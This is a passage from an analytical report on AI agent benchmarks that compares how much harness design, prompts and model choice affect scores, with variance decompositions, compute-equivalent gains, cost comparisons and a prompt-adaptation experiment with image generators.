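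Three of the six reversals also depend on a gap of half a point, which is one outcome out of 200. GLM-5.1 led Kimi K2.6 by that much in the minimal harness, and Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 by that much in the improved one. Both pairs were tied in the first run, which leaves only three reversals.

No model's score changed by more than one point between the two runs, which is unusually close agreement for an agent. If just ten of the 100 tasks in each cell were equally likely to be passed or failed, all nine pairs of runs would agree to within a point only about once in 500 experiments. But both runs used the same 100 tasks, so their agreement doesn't show how the models would rank on different ones. If two models had different outcomes on only 12 tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be about 3.5 points. Six of the nine gaps between models in this grid are 2.5 points or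 less, and the largest is 5.

The evidence for the harness effect is stronger. All three models improved at each step from the minimal version to the full one, gaining at least 8.5 points overall. The experiment gives good evidence that a bare harness holds these models back, but little evidence about which model is best in each harness. It cost only $216 in API fees, so repeating it with more tasks and a wider range of models would be affordable.

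### A grid with the opposite result

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran another three-by-three grid in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, testing three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 repair tasks from a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. Each model ran at its highest reasoning setting, with a 50-minute limit per task. The mini-swe-agent harness offers only a bash tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Developers use all three harnesses, and none is a deliberately weakened version of another.

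| Score (%) | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six differences between harnesses was statistically significant: the 1.7-point difference between Kimi K3's scores in Pi and OpenCode. With six tests, one such result could easily be chance. Inkling did clearly worse in Pi than in either of the other two harnesses.

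The next table breaks down both grids in the same way, in squared points. (Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

| Source of variance | SWE-bench Verified grid | SWE-Bench Pro V2 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Harness main effect | 16.7 | 1.6 |
| Model main effect | 0.6 | 14.7 |
| Interaction | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Total | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| HV/MV | 7.8 | 0.2 |

The two grids have almost the same total variance and almost the same interaction, but the sizes of the model and harness main effects are swapped. By the thesis's own test, a larger model variance than harness variance on long tasks would be evidence against the thesis if the models were comparable. A defender could reply that Inkling isn't comparable with the other two models.

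Accuracy also leaves out much of what the harness changed. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, where it scored 1.5 points lower. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses, so the harness's effect on token use depends on the model.

### The range of models

Inkling produces most of the model variance in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 grid. Without it, the average harness variance is 0.4 and the average model variance is 0.5, both small enough to be noise. The pattern is sharper on the 51 hardest tasks, where GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each succeeded in 131 of 153 attempts across the three harnesses and Inkling succeeded in 82. On these tasks, the model is by far the biggest influence on the score when Inkling is included, but the model main effect is exactly zero when it is left out.

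*MedicalHarness* shows the same dependence in a larger experiment. It ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks of four kinds. In MedTool, the agent selects and runs clinical calculators. In MedMemory, it finds a fact in a long patient history. In MedPlanning, it processes files of clinical data, for example to find trials a patient could join. In MedWeb, it completes hospital paperwork in a browser. The repeated runs allowed the study to separate random variation from the interaction between model and harness.

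| Kind of task | Model (% of variance) | Harness (% of variance) | Interaction (% of variance) | Repeated runs (% of variance) | HV/MV, all five models | HV/MV, three main models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedTool | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| MedMemory | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 0.64 | 1.45 |
| MedPlanning | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| MedWeb | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

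Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounts for 58% of the variance in scores, and the harness and the interaction between model and harness account for 12% each. With all five models, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness on every kind of task. With only the three models in the paper's main results, and the same harnesses and tasks, the ratio of the harness effect to the model effect on MedMemory rises from 0.64 to 1.45, so changing the harness moved scores more than changing the model.

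An HV/MV ratio therefore describes only the models, harnesses and tasks it was measured on. The percentages in *MedicalHarness* also may not carry over to the largest commercial models, because the models it tested had at most 120 billion parameters and no combination averaged above 10% on MedPlanning.

### The quality of the weakest harness

Harness variance depends just as much on which harnesses are compared. In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex did better than the harnesses it normally uses. It measured the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need.

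METR's ReAct harness is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In its Triframe harness, before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. METR compared ReAct with Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex for GPT-5. When it resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

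This result is surprising next to the CORE-Bench results, where Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. The two results are compatible if CORE-Agent was a poor harness for that model and ReAct a good one. In preliminary tests, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR thus compared each product harness with whichever of its own harnesses seemed to suit the model better. The comparison shows that a simple harness can match a well-known one, but it doesn't show that every harness would have done as well.

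Several things may have held the product harnesses back. Claude Code and Codex are designed mainly for people who check in on the work, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted. METR's integration with the two harnesses was also imperfect, and METR thought that extra prompting against giving up early might help moderately. More tokens probably would not help, because quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result. The measured difference between harnesses was not statistically significant, so they could still differ in performance. METR doubted that the specialised GPT-5-Codex model would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be sizeable.

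#### Finishing the task

In *MedicalHarness*, weak harnesses often lost points because the agent never gave an answer. On the MedTool and MedMemory tasks, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points for the same model. The ZeroClaw harness running Qwen3.6, for example, reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 MedTool runs. On the questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Much of the difference between harnesses on these tasks therefore comes from whether the agent finishes, and less from how well it reasons.

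Grading can add to this variance or hide it. The agents were supposed to write their answers to a file, but 14% of MedTool answers and 17% of MedMemory answers appeared only in the final message. *MedicalHarness* accepted answers in either place. If it had graded only the file, the MedMemory scores of one model, Nemotron-3.5, would have fallen from 55–71% to 20–43%, and some harnesses would have changed places in the ranking. A reader might then have mistaken a difference in where agents wrote their answers for a difference in how well the harnesses support memory.

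#### Harnesses that do the model's work

A strong harness can make models look alike by taking over the decisions on which they differ. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. In the paper's benchmark, an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable source, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned set. The original harness did nearly all of this itself, including retrying failed downloads and assembling the final submission.

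On one of the tasks, they ran seven models in this harness and in one that left every decision to the model. In the original harness, all seven submitted identical, correct files, so the model variance was zero. In the second harness, four still got perfect scores, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B got zero. These averages come from only five runs per model, and the zeros partly reflect trouble writing out and submitting the records. Still, someone who used only the original harness would have concluded that the choice of model didn't matter.

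This may be good news for users, since a cheap model in such a harness does the job as well as an expensive one, but it also removes the difference in scores that anyone measuring the models needs to see.

### Where the interaction comes from

In the grids so far, the interaction between model and harness accounts for roughly a tenth of the variance in scores. *MedicalHarness* built its own harness and switched off one feature at a time to look for causes.

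One feature was a written plan that the harness showed the model at every turn. Removing it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on the browser tasks by 18 points, to near zero, and cut its typical run from 176.5 turns to 63. That model apparently needed the reminder to keep working. The same change made no clear difference to Qwen3.6's success rate on those tasks.

Another change hid the tools behind a search function, which some harnesses do to save space in the context. The model was supposed to search for a tool and then run it through a separate command, but both models tended to call the tool directly by its name, as they would in an ordinary harness, and the harness rejected the call. For Qwen3.6 this happened in 95 of 96 MedTool runs and tripled its token use without changing its score. GPT-OSS-120B scored lower on all four kinds of task, by up to 15 points. A harness could keep the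 search function and avoid this problem by making each tool directly callable once the model had found it.

Such mismatches make it hard to name a best harness. The leading harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only 2 of the 20 combinations of model and task type, and in both it was Claude Code with GPT-OSS-120B. Anthropic developed Claude Code for its own models, so a harness can also suit a model it wasn't designed for.

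### Scores near 100%

A model that already solves 96% of tasks can gain at most 4 points from a better harness. This ceiling limits the harness variance for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 grid, regardless of harness quality. It also limits the differences between strong models, so a weak model such as Inkling stands out.

Odds of success, the number of successes for each failure, give a fairer comparison between high and middling scores. Switching from the Pi harness to OpenCode cut Inkling's failure rate from 15.9% to 8.4%, which doubled its odds. Kimi K3's failure rate fell from 4.0% to 2.3%, raising its odds by a factor of 1.8, though this estimate is uncertain because it rests on few failures. In the SWE-bench Verified grid, GLM-5.1's gain of 13 points between the minimal and full harnesses raised its odds by a factor of only 1.7. By this measure, the choice between two ordinary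 harnesses affected Inkling about as much as the choice between the minimal and full harnesses affected GLM-5.1.

The ceiling therefore explains part of the difference between the two studies, but not why the model matters more than the harness in one of them. On the 51 hardest tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, six of which even the best combination of model and harness failed, the ratio HV/MV is about 0.1, lower than on the full set. Inkling trails on these tasks by more than its scores vary between harnesses.

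### Single outcomes and average scores

Dan and colleagues report that the model explains 2.65% of the variance in single outcomes and the harness 0.29%, counting each attempt as 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it didn't. The much larger figures in *MedicalHarness*, 58% and 12%, are shares of the variance in average scores, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly.

The choice of model and harness explains little of the variation in single outcomes. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 grid, 31.7% of the variation comes from some tasks being harder than others. Another 65.0% is not explained by the model, the harness, their interaction or the average difficulty of each task. This part includes luck and the tendency of particular combinations of model and harness to do well on particular tasks. Averaging over 642 tasks cancels much of this variation, so the differences between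 models and harnesses become visible. Knowing that an agent runs on Kimi K3 instead of Inkling does little to predict whether it will solve a given task, but agents running on Kimi K3 solve about 55 more tasks over the full set.

The two kinds of percentage can be converted. If the average success rate is p, the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p). In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 grid p is 0.939, so this variance is about 0.057, or 570 squared points. Dividing the main effects by 570 gives 2.6% for the model and 0.3% for the harness, close to the published figures. In the SWE-bench Verified grid p is 0.581 and the variance of a single outcome is about 2,430 squared points. The same step gives the following:

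| Share of single-outcome variance (%) | SWE-bench Verified grid | SWE-Bench Pro V2 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.02 | 2.6 |
| Harness | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Even in the experiment behind the Binding Constraint Thesis, where the harness made an average difference of 10 points, it explains less than 1% of the variance in single outcomes, so a share of 0.3% is not evidence that harnesses are unimportant. The table also shows that the studies disagree much more about model effects, which differ by a factor of more than 100, than about harness effects, which differ by a factor of about 2.4. The studies conflict mainly because one chose three similar models and the other included one that was much weaker.

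The choice of measure doesn't determine which effect is larger. Zhang and colleagues also analysed single outcomes on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and found a larger share for the harness (2.9%) than for the model (0.8%). They had only 15 tasks for each combination, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

### Whether rankings survive a change of harness

Finding the best model requires a ranking that holds across harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how consistent model rankings are across harnesses on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, using 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks.

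Their measure of agreement asks how similarly two randomly chosen harnesses would rank the same models on the same tasks. With a very large number of tasks, it becomes

agreement = Var(α) / [Var(α) + Var(γ)]

where α is the model main effect and γ the interaction. The harness main effect doesn't appear, because a harness that raises every model equally leaves the order unchanged. A value of 1 means that the harnesses agree perfectly, and a value near 0 means that the ranking in one harness says almost nothing about the ranking in another.

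The formula, applied to the average scores in the earlier tables, gives 1 for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, even though both models' scores dropped 34 points. It gives about 0.87 for the SWE-Bench Pro V2 grid but only about 0.24 for the SWE-bench Verified grid, where the models were almost equal and small differences could reorder them. These rough figures count chance variation as interaction. Hardy and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to the individual outcomes on the log-odds scale, which reduces the distortion near 0% and 100%.

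They found similarly wide variation between benchmarks. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. Agreement was high on CORE-Bench Hard, even though Opus 4.5 gained a lot there from Claude Code, because the 34 models tested differed so much in ability that most pairs kept their order even when some models gained more than others.

The individual estimates are uncertain. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so agreement between harnesses could be anywhere from almost none to moderate. No benchmark had more than three harnesses, and many model-harness combinations were missing. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both harnesses, so there is almost no direct evidence about interaction on that benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also count one model at two levels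 of reasoning effort as two models, which attributes some variance to the model that would otherwise be attributed to the setup.

Across all nine benchmarks pooled together, the estimated probability that models had a larger main effect than harnesses was about 50%. The harness seemed to have more influence than the model on which tasks an agent solved, with a probability of 84%. This fits the CORE-Bench runs in which Opus 4.5 got the same score in two harnesses but different outcomes on 12 of 39 tasks.

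Adding tasks does little to make a ranking of models independent of the harness. If an evaluator uses a single harness, the models that happen to suit that harness keep the same advantage on every new task, so the advantage never averages out. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153, and by no more than about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine would help more, raising the projected reliability of an overall ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Adding harnesses would reduce the problem directly but multiply the cost.

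The same leaderboard ranks complete agents much more reliably than models. When Hardy and colleagues treated each model and harness together as one system, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. A company choosing between finished agents can therefore put considerable trust in such a ranking for similar tasks. The ranking is a much weaker guide to which model will work best in a company's own harness, so a company building one would learn more by testing the two or three leading models in it.

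## What better prompts and harnesses are worth in compute, money and newer models

A developer who wants better results can improve the harness, pay for more computation on each task, or switch to a newer model. Benchmark points are a poor guide to this choice, because five points may be easy to gain on one benchmark and hard to gain on another. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the gains from prompts and harnesses in other units, such as the extra training compute that would bring the same improvement, or the price of reaching a given accuracy.

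### Compute-equivalent gain

Epoch AI introduced its conversion in a 2023 analysis of "post-training enhancements", meaning techniques that improve a model after its main training run. Suppose that a developer trains a model with compute C, and that an enhancement then raises its score to p. Let C′ be the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would also score p. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

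On GSM8K, adding worked reasoning to the prompt (chain-of-thought prompting) raised the score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both models on the same 780 billion tokens. Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens operations, which is about 2.9 × 10²³ for the smaller model and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for the larger. On this benchmark, the better prompt was therefore equivalent to at least a roughly ninefold increase in training compute.

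The table gives a selection of Epoch AI's estimates. Its last column compares the computation needed for each answer with and without the enhancement.

| Type | Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training (% of original) | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Worked examples | About 2 to over 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
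| Tools | Toolformer (calculator, search and three others) | None to over 20 | 0.1 | Unchanged |
| Tools | WebGPT (web browser) | About 13 | 0.01 | Unchanged |
| Harness | LATS (tree search over attempts) | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing an answer | A trained verifier picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 | 0.05 | About 200 times |
| Training data | Carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 to over 67 | 10 | Unchanged |
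| Training data | Coding puzzles that a model wrote and solved | Over 22 | 0.04 | Unchanged |

Most of the estimates were above 5 and several were above 20, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Only the two prompting rows and LATS leave the model's weights unchanged, so the other rows don't measure the value of a better setup as B(M, H) defines it. All the figures come from models released by 2023, such as GPT-3 and PaLM. Developers have since built some of these techniques into ordinary training, so the table shows what the techniques added to models that lacked them.

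#### The cost of running the model

The 1% figure excludes the compute used each time the model runs, which can be large. LATS, for example, uses about 80 times as much compute per problem as a single attempt. It has a model write several versions of a program, test them, comment on what went wrong and continue from the most promising one. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic few-shot prompt. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, although OpenAI has published neither figure.

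Whether a harness like LATS takes less compute than training a larger model depends on how many answers someone needs. Suppose a model has 120 billion parameters and took 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Under the usual rule for using training compute efficiently, a model trained with ten times the compute has √10 times as many parameters, so each of its answers takes about 3.2 times as many operations. A 1,000-token answer from the smaller model takes 2 × 120 billion × 1,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. With the harness, each answer from the smaller model takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ more operations than an answer from the larger model. Training the larger model takes an extra 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the harness uses less compute in total up to about a billion answers.

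A safety evaluator testing whether a model can do something dangerous needs far fewer answers than that, so the harness is almost free. A company with a very popular product could need more than a billion answers, and would then do better with the larger model.

### Where the conversion breaks down

The PaLM example directly compares two real models. Where no suitable larger model existed, Epoch AI sometimes fitted a line to a few scores and extended it. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds m points and an enhancement adds g points, the enhancement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(g/m). On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, and LATS scored 39 points higher than a simpler harness. With m = 15 and g = 39, LATS is equivalent to about 400 times the training compute, but the line is based on only two scores. For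 one combination of techniques on a mathematics benchmark, a fitted line gave a gain of 1.2 million times. Epoch AI describes some of these estimates as implausibly high.

A gain can also be large because extra compute barely raises the benchmark score. According to Guo and colleagues, Meta used 4.4 times as many GPU hours to train the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as the 70-billion version (30.84 million against 7.0 million). The larger model scored 2.6 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1.7 points higher on GSM8K. At those rates, a prompt that added 3 points to both scores would have a gain of 4.4^(3/2.6), or about 5.5, on MMLU and 4.4^(3/1.7), or about 14, on GSM8K, because the extra compute raised the GSM8K score less.

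No amount of training compute can match some enhancements. A model without tools can't edit a file or book a flight, so C′ doesn't exist and the ratio is undefined. Epoch AI gave no estimate for many of the agents it reviewed for this reason, so the method is weakest for agent harnesses, the kind that matters most today.

Gains also vary widely between tasks. Toolformer did much better on arithmetic with its calculator but no better on translation with its translation tool. Epoch AI repeated its chain-of-thought estimate with another family of models, which had probably received a more suitable amount of training for their size than PaLM. On seven of eight datasets, most of them not mathematical, the gain was between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions, chain of thought raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 points, but the estimated gain was 0.05, which would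 normally mean that chain of thought was harmful. The estimate was so low because the larger model did worse than the smaller one on those questions, so the fitted line sloped downward.

The estimates are probably biased upward by how results were selected. Researchers who publish a technique tend to test it where it works well, and Epoch AI usually kept the highest estimate when it could calculate several from one benchmark.

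#### Adding techniques together

Epoch AI doubts that the gains from different techniques multiply. If they did, chain of thought (9), Toolformer (20) and the verifier (26) would together give a factor of nearly 4,700. Epoch AI expects diminishing returns when several techniques address the same task, but few of the studies it reviewed tested techniques both separately and together.

Google's Minerva is a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific papers. That training had an estimated gain of 5 on both GSM8K and a set of science and mathematics questions. Letting the model answer each question many times and submit its most common answer raised the total gain to 6 on GSM8K (1.2 times the gain from training alone) and to 12 on the other set (2.4 times), at 16 or more times the running cost. These totals also depend on fitted lines, so they are more useful as an illustration than as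 precise measurements.

### Price and accuracy on one leaderboard

Harnesses can also be compared by price, which doesn't require imagining a model that nobody has trained. In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared the accuracy that different harnesses achieved for a given amount of money. They used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records each run's accuracy and its cost in API fees. Their data covered 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on eight benchmarks, including CORE-Bench Hard, GAIA and SWE-bench Verified Mini. On most of these, the leaderboard's team had run models in a specialist harness for that benchmark and in HAL Generalist, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

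#### What the regression measured

Gundlach and colleagues first predicted the log-odds of success from the benchmark and the price alone:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = benchmark term + b × ln(price)

The first equation, based on benchmark and price, had an adjusted R² of 0.519, meaning that it explained about 52% of the variation after a correction for the number of terms. Adding a term for each harness to this equation improved the fit more than adding a term for each model to it did. Adding both sets in sequence gave a similar result in either order.

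This finding doesn't show that harnesses matter more than models. Better models often cost more, so the price term in the first equation may already account for some of the difference between models. Harness terms can also fit the data more easily, because most harnesses ran on only one benchmark, while a model's term has to fit its results on every benchmark it ran on. A single term can't describe a model that is good at repairing code but bad at using a browser. Hardy and colleagues analysed accuracy on the same leaderboard and found about an even chance that models had the larger main effect.

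#### The hundredfold saving

In the strongest cases, a specialist harness reached the same accuracy as HAL Generalist at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues compare this saving with the price of running models at a fixed level of performance, which they estimate falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold saving is worth about two years of waiting for cheaper models. The saving from a better harness is a one-time gain, while model prices can keep falling.

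The clearest cost differences were on CORE-Bench Hard, where they sometimes reached a factor of 100. The charts behind these comparisons show the cheapest way to reach each level of accuracy in each harness, so a saving can combine a better harness with a cheaper model. A developer who changes only the harness may not save a hundredfold. CORE-Bench is also the benchmark whose public leaderboard scores still contained grading errors.

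Most of the specialist harnesses raised accuracy on average, but some did so only by using many more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis for scientific research, a harness that has the model debug its own code made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, switching from HAL Generalist to HF Open Deep Research improved some models and made others less accurate, more expensive or both. Two models picked at random had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order in both GAIA harnesses, so a model's good value in one was weak evidence of its value in the other.

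#### How far to trust the result

Nearly all these comparisons use HAL Generalist as the baseline, so they measure the advantage of other harnesses over that one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of these harnesses would have looked far better against a baseline without tool calls. A stronger general harness as the baseline would presumably have made them look worse. Part of the specialist harnesses' lead might also come from features that help on only one benchmark, although many of these harnesses are fairly general in design.

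Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under the researchers' guidance. The researchers describe the work as a first pass and have published the code, so others can check it. An independent check would be especially valuable because an error in how the code matched runs or prices could affect every chart. The data also can't show which part of a harness produced a saving, or whether harnesses have improved over time.

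Gundlach and colleagues suggest that good harnesses might let cheap models compete with expensive ones, or might help expensive models more, and that a company such as Anthropic can adjust its model and harness to each other in a way outsiders can't copy. They think the second outcome is more likely, but they can't confirm this with their data.

### Harness changes and model changes on SWE-bench Verified

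SWE-bench Verified has enough published results to compare the two kinds of change over several generations of models. Guo and colleagues collected scores from many sources. The next table shows the lowest and highest scores for each of six models, excluding results that the models' developers obtained in private harnesses. The last column gives the difference between the two scores in log-odds.

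| Model | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Range (points) | Range (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 (SWE-agent) | 38.8 (Agentless) | 15.6 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6 (SWE-agent) | 53.6 (PatchPilot) | 20.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.2 (SWE-agent with tools) | 10.4 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.4 (SWE-agent with tools) | 7.5 | 0.35 |
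| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6 (mini-SWE-agent) | 73.2 (SWE-agent with tools) | 5.6 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 (mini-SWE-agent) | 77.6 (OpenHands) | 0.8 | 0.05 |

For GPT-4o, the change in log-odds is ln(0.388/0.612) − ln(0.232/0.768) = −0.46 + 1.20 = 0.74. The best harness roughly doubled the model's odds of repairing a bug, since e^0.74 is about 2.1.

#### Upgrades that a harness could replace

In some pairs of rows, an older model in a better harness scored about as well as its successor in a simpler one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.6% in PatchPilot, a harness with fixed stages for reproducing, locating and repairing a bug. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which is only about 100 lines of Python. Similarly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.2% in SWE-agent with tools, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent.

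Harness improvements can also be measured in months of model progress. In SWE-agent with tools, the score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 72.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, an increase of 1.00 in log-odds. The two versions date from October 2024 and May 2025, a little under seven months apart. At that rate, the harness range for GPT-4o is worth about five months and the range for Claude Sonnet 4 a little over two. The conversion is rough because it applies the pace of Anthropic's models to an OpenAI model and assumes that the harness didn't change.

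#### Mixed model versions

Guo and colleagues group Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.5 and report a range of 73.2% to 77.6%. The lower score comes from Opus 4 and the higher one from Opus 4.5, so the difference includes a change of model and can't be used to estimate the harness effect for either one. The range is 0.24 in log-odds, about a third of the range for GPT-4o, which would suggest that harnesses matter much less for newer models if both scores came from the same model.

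Looking at each model separately leaves very little evidence about Opus 4.5. Its range of 0.05 comes from only two harnesses, both reasonably good. GPT-4o's low score comes from an early version of SWE-agent, and the survey lists no run of Opus 4.5 in that version. Ranges also tend to grow as more harnesses are tried, and the survey lists six for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Including the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 in its own harness would widen the range to 0.25, though Anthropic may also have used different reasoning settings.

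Reasoning settings affect the other comparisons too. In mini-SWE-agent, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with extended reasoning and 74.4% with medium effort, a larger difference than the one between the two harnesses. Guo and colleagues attribute the 2-to-4-point lead of developers' private harnesses over public ones to harness design, but the reasoning settings behind the published scores aren't matched closely enough to establish that.

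The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also mix two versions of the model. The 33.6% score is dated June 2024, while at least some of the others used the October version. Without that score, the range shrinks from 20 points to 4.6, or 0.18 in log-odds. But *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* reports 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a public harness that isn't in the survey's table, so the table's highest score for the model is too low.

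The three rows from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 are easier to compare because they use the same two named harnesses. The range falls from 0.43 to 0.35 to 0.27, which is consistent with newer models depending less on which of the two is used. But this is weak evidence, because there are only three values, they come from uncoordinated tests, and Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 belong to the same generation.

### An experiment on people's prompts

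In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested how ordinary people change their prompts when they get a better model, which leaderboards can't show. In December 2023, they randomly assigned people to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt first. Participants didn't know which one they had.

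Each person saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to try to reproduce it, submitting at least 10 prompts. The image generator kept no memory of earlier prompts. People whose best image was among the closest 20% earned an $8 bonus on top of their $4 payment. The analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers generated ten images and used software to measure their similarity to the target.

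#### Separating the model from the prompts

People with DALL-E 3 produced images closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2 did, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, without being told to. To find out how much the longer prompts contributed, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. The table shows the change in similarity relative to DALL-E 2 running its own users' prompts.

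| | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Run on DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0020 |
| Run on DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

Upgrading to the new model but keeping the old prompts brought 0.0084 of the improvement, or 51%. Replacing the old prompts with the new ones brought another 0.0079, or 48%. The researchers estimated each effect separately, so the shares don't add up to exactly 100%.

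The even split depends on the order of the two changes. If people had switched to the new prompts before upgrading, the prompts would have added 0.0020, which is about 12% of the improvement and could easily be chance. The extra detail in the new prompts was useful mainly to a model that could act on it, so much of the gain came from the combination. The 51–48 split is relevant for a user who upgrades first and then learns how to use the new model, but it is imprecise. The reported p-value for the prompting effect (0.024) implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so the true share could be far from a half.

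#### When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts

Automatic rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3 in this task. GPT-4 tended to add details or change the phrasing, which can make a vague request more interesting but makes the image less like a specific target. People couldn't see the rewritten prompts, so they couldn't tell why a careful correction had failed. GPT-4 had not seen the target image, and nothing in the system checked whether a rewritten prompt produced a closer match, as prompt optimisation would have done.

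A second experiment, in the summer of 2025, gave 1,857 participants in similar groups the open-ended task of designing a logo from a short brief. One brief was for a family brewery in Vermont whose logo had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. People with DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about 25% longer and got better results. This time, the model accounted for about 93% of the improvement, and the changed prompts accounted for about 7%, a share that was not statistically significant. GPT-4's rewriting made no significant difference.

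The contrast fits the distinction between phrasing and task information. In the copying task, the model could learn what the target looked like only from the prompt, so every accurate detail helped. Many different logos could satisfy the same brief, so extra details had less effect on quality. The measurement might also explain some of the difference, because a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged which logo in each pair was better. Human judges disagreed too much about many of the logos for Jahani and colleagues to use their judgments as a reliable standard.

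#### From images to text

The copying task resembles text work where the user wants a specific result, such as a program that must match an existing system or a report that must follow a company's format. A new model may be able to follow detailed instructions that its predecessor didn't follow, and users who keep their old prompts would then miss part of the gain. The rewriting result also gives developers reason to be cautious about any hidden step that adds details the user didn't request.

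The 48% figure itself shouldn't hold for text models in harnesses. Jahani and colleagues tested a single upgrade between two image generators that had no tools or memory and couldn't ask what the user meant. A text model in a harness can open the existing program, test it and ask the user questions, so the user doesn't have to put every detail into the first prompt. Jahani and colleagues suggest that the same mechanisms may operate in writing, programming and research, but leave that for further experiments.

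## Automatic search for better prompts and harnesses

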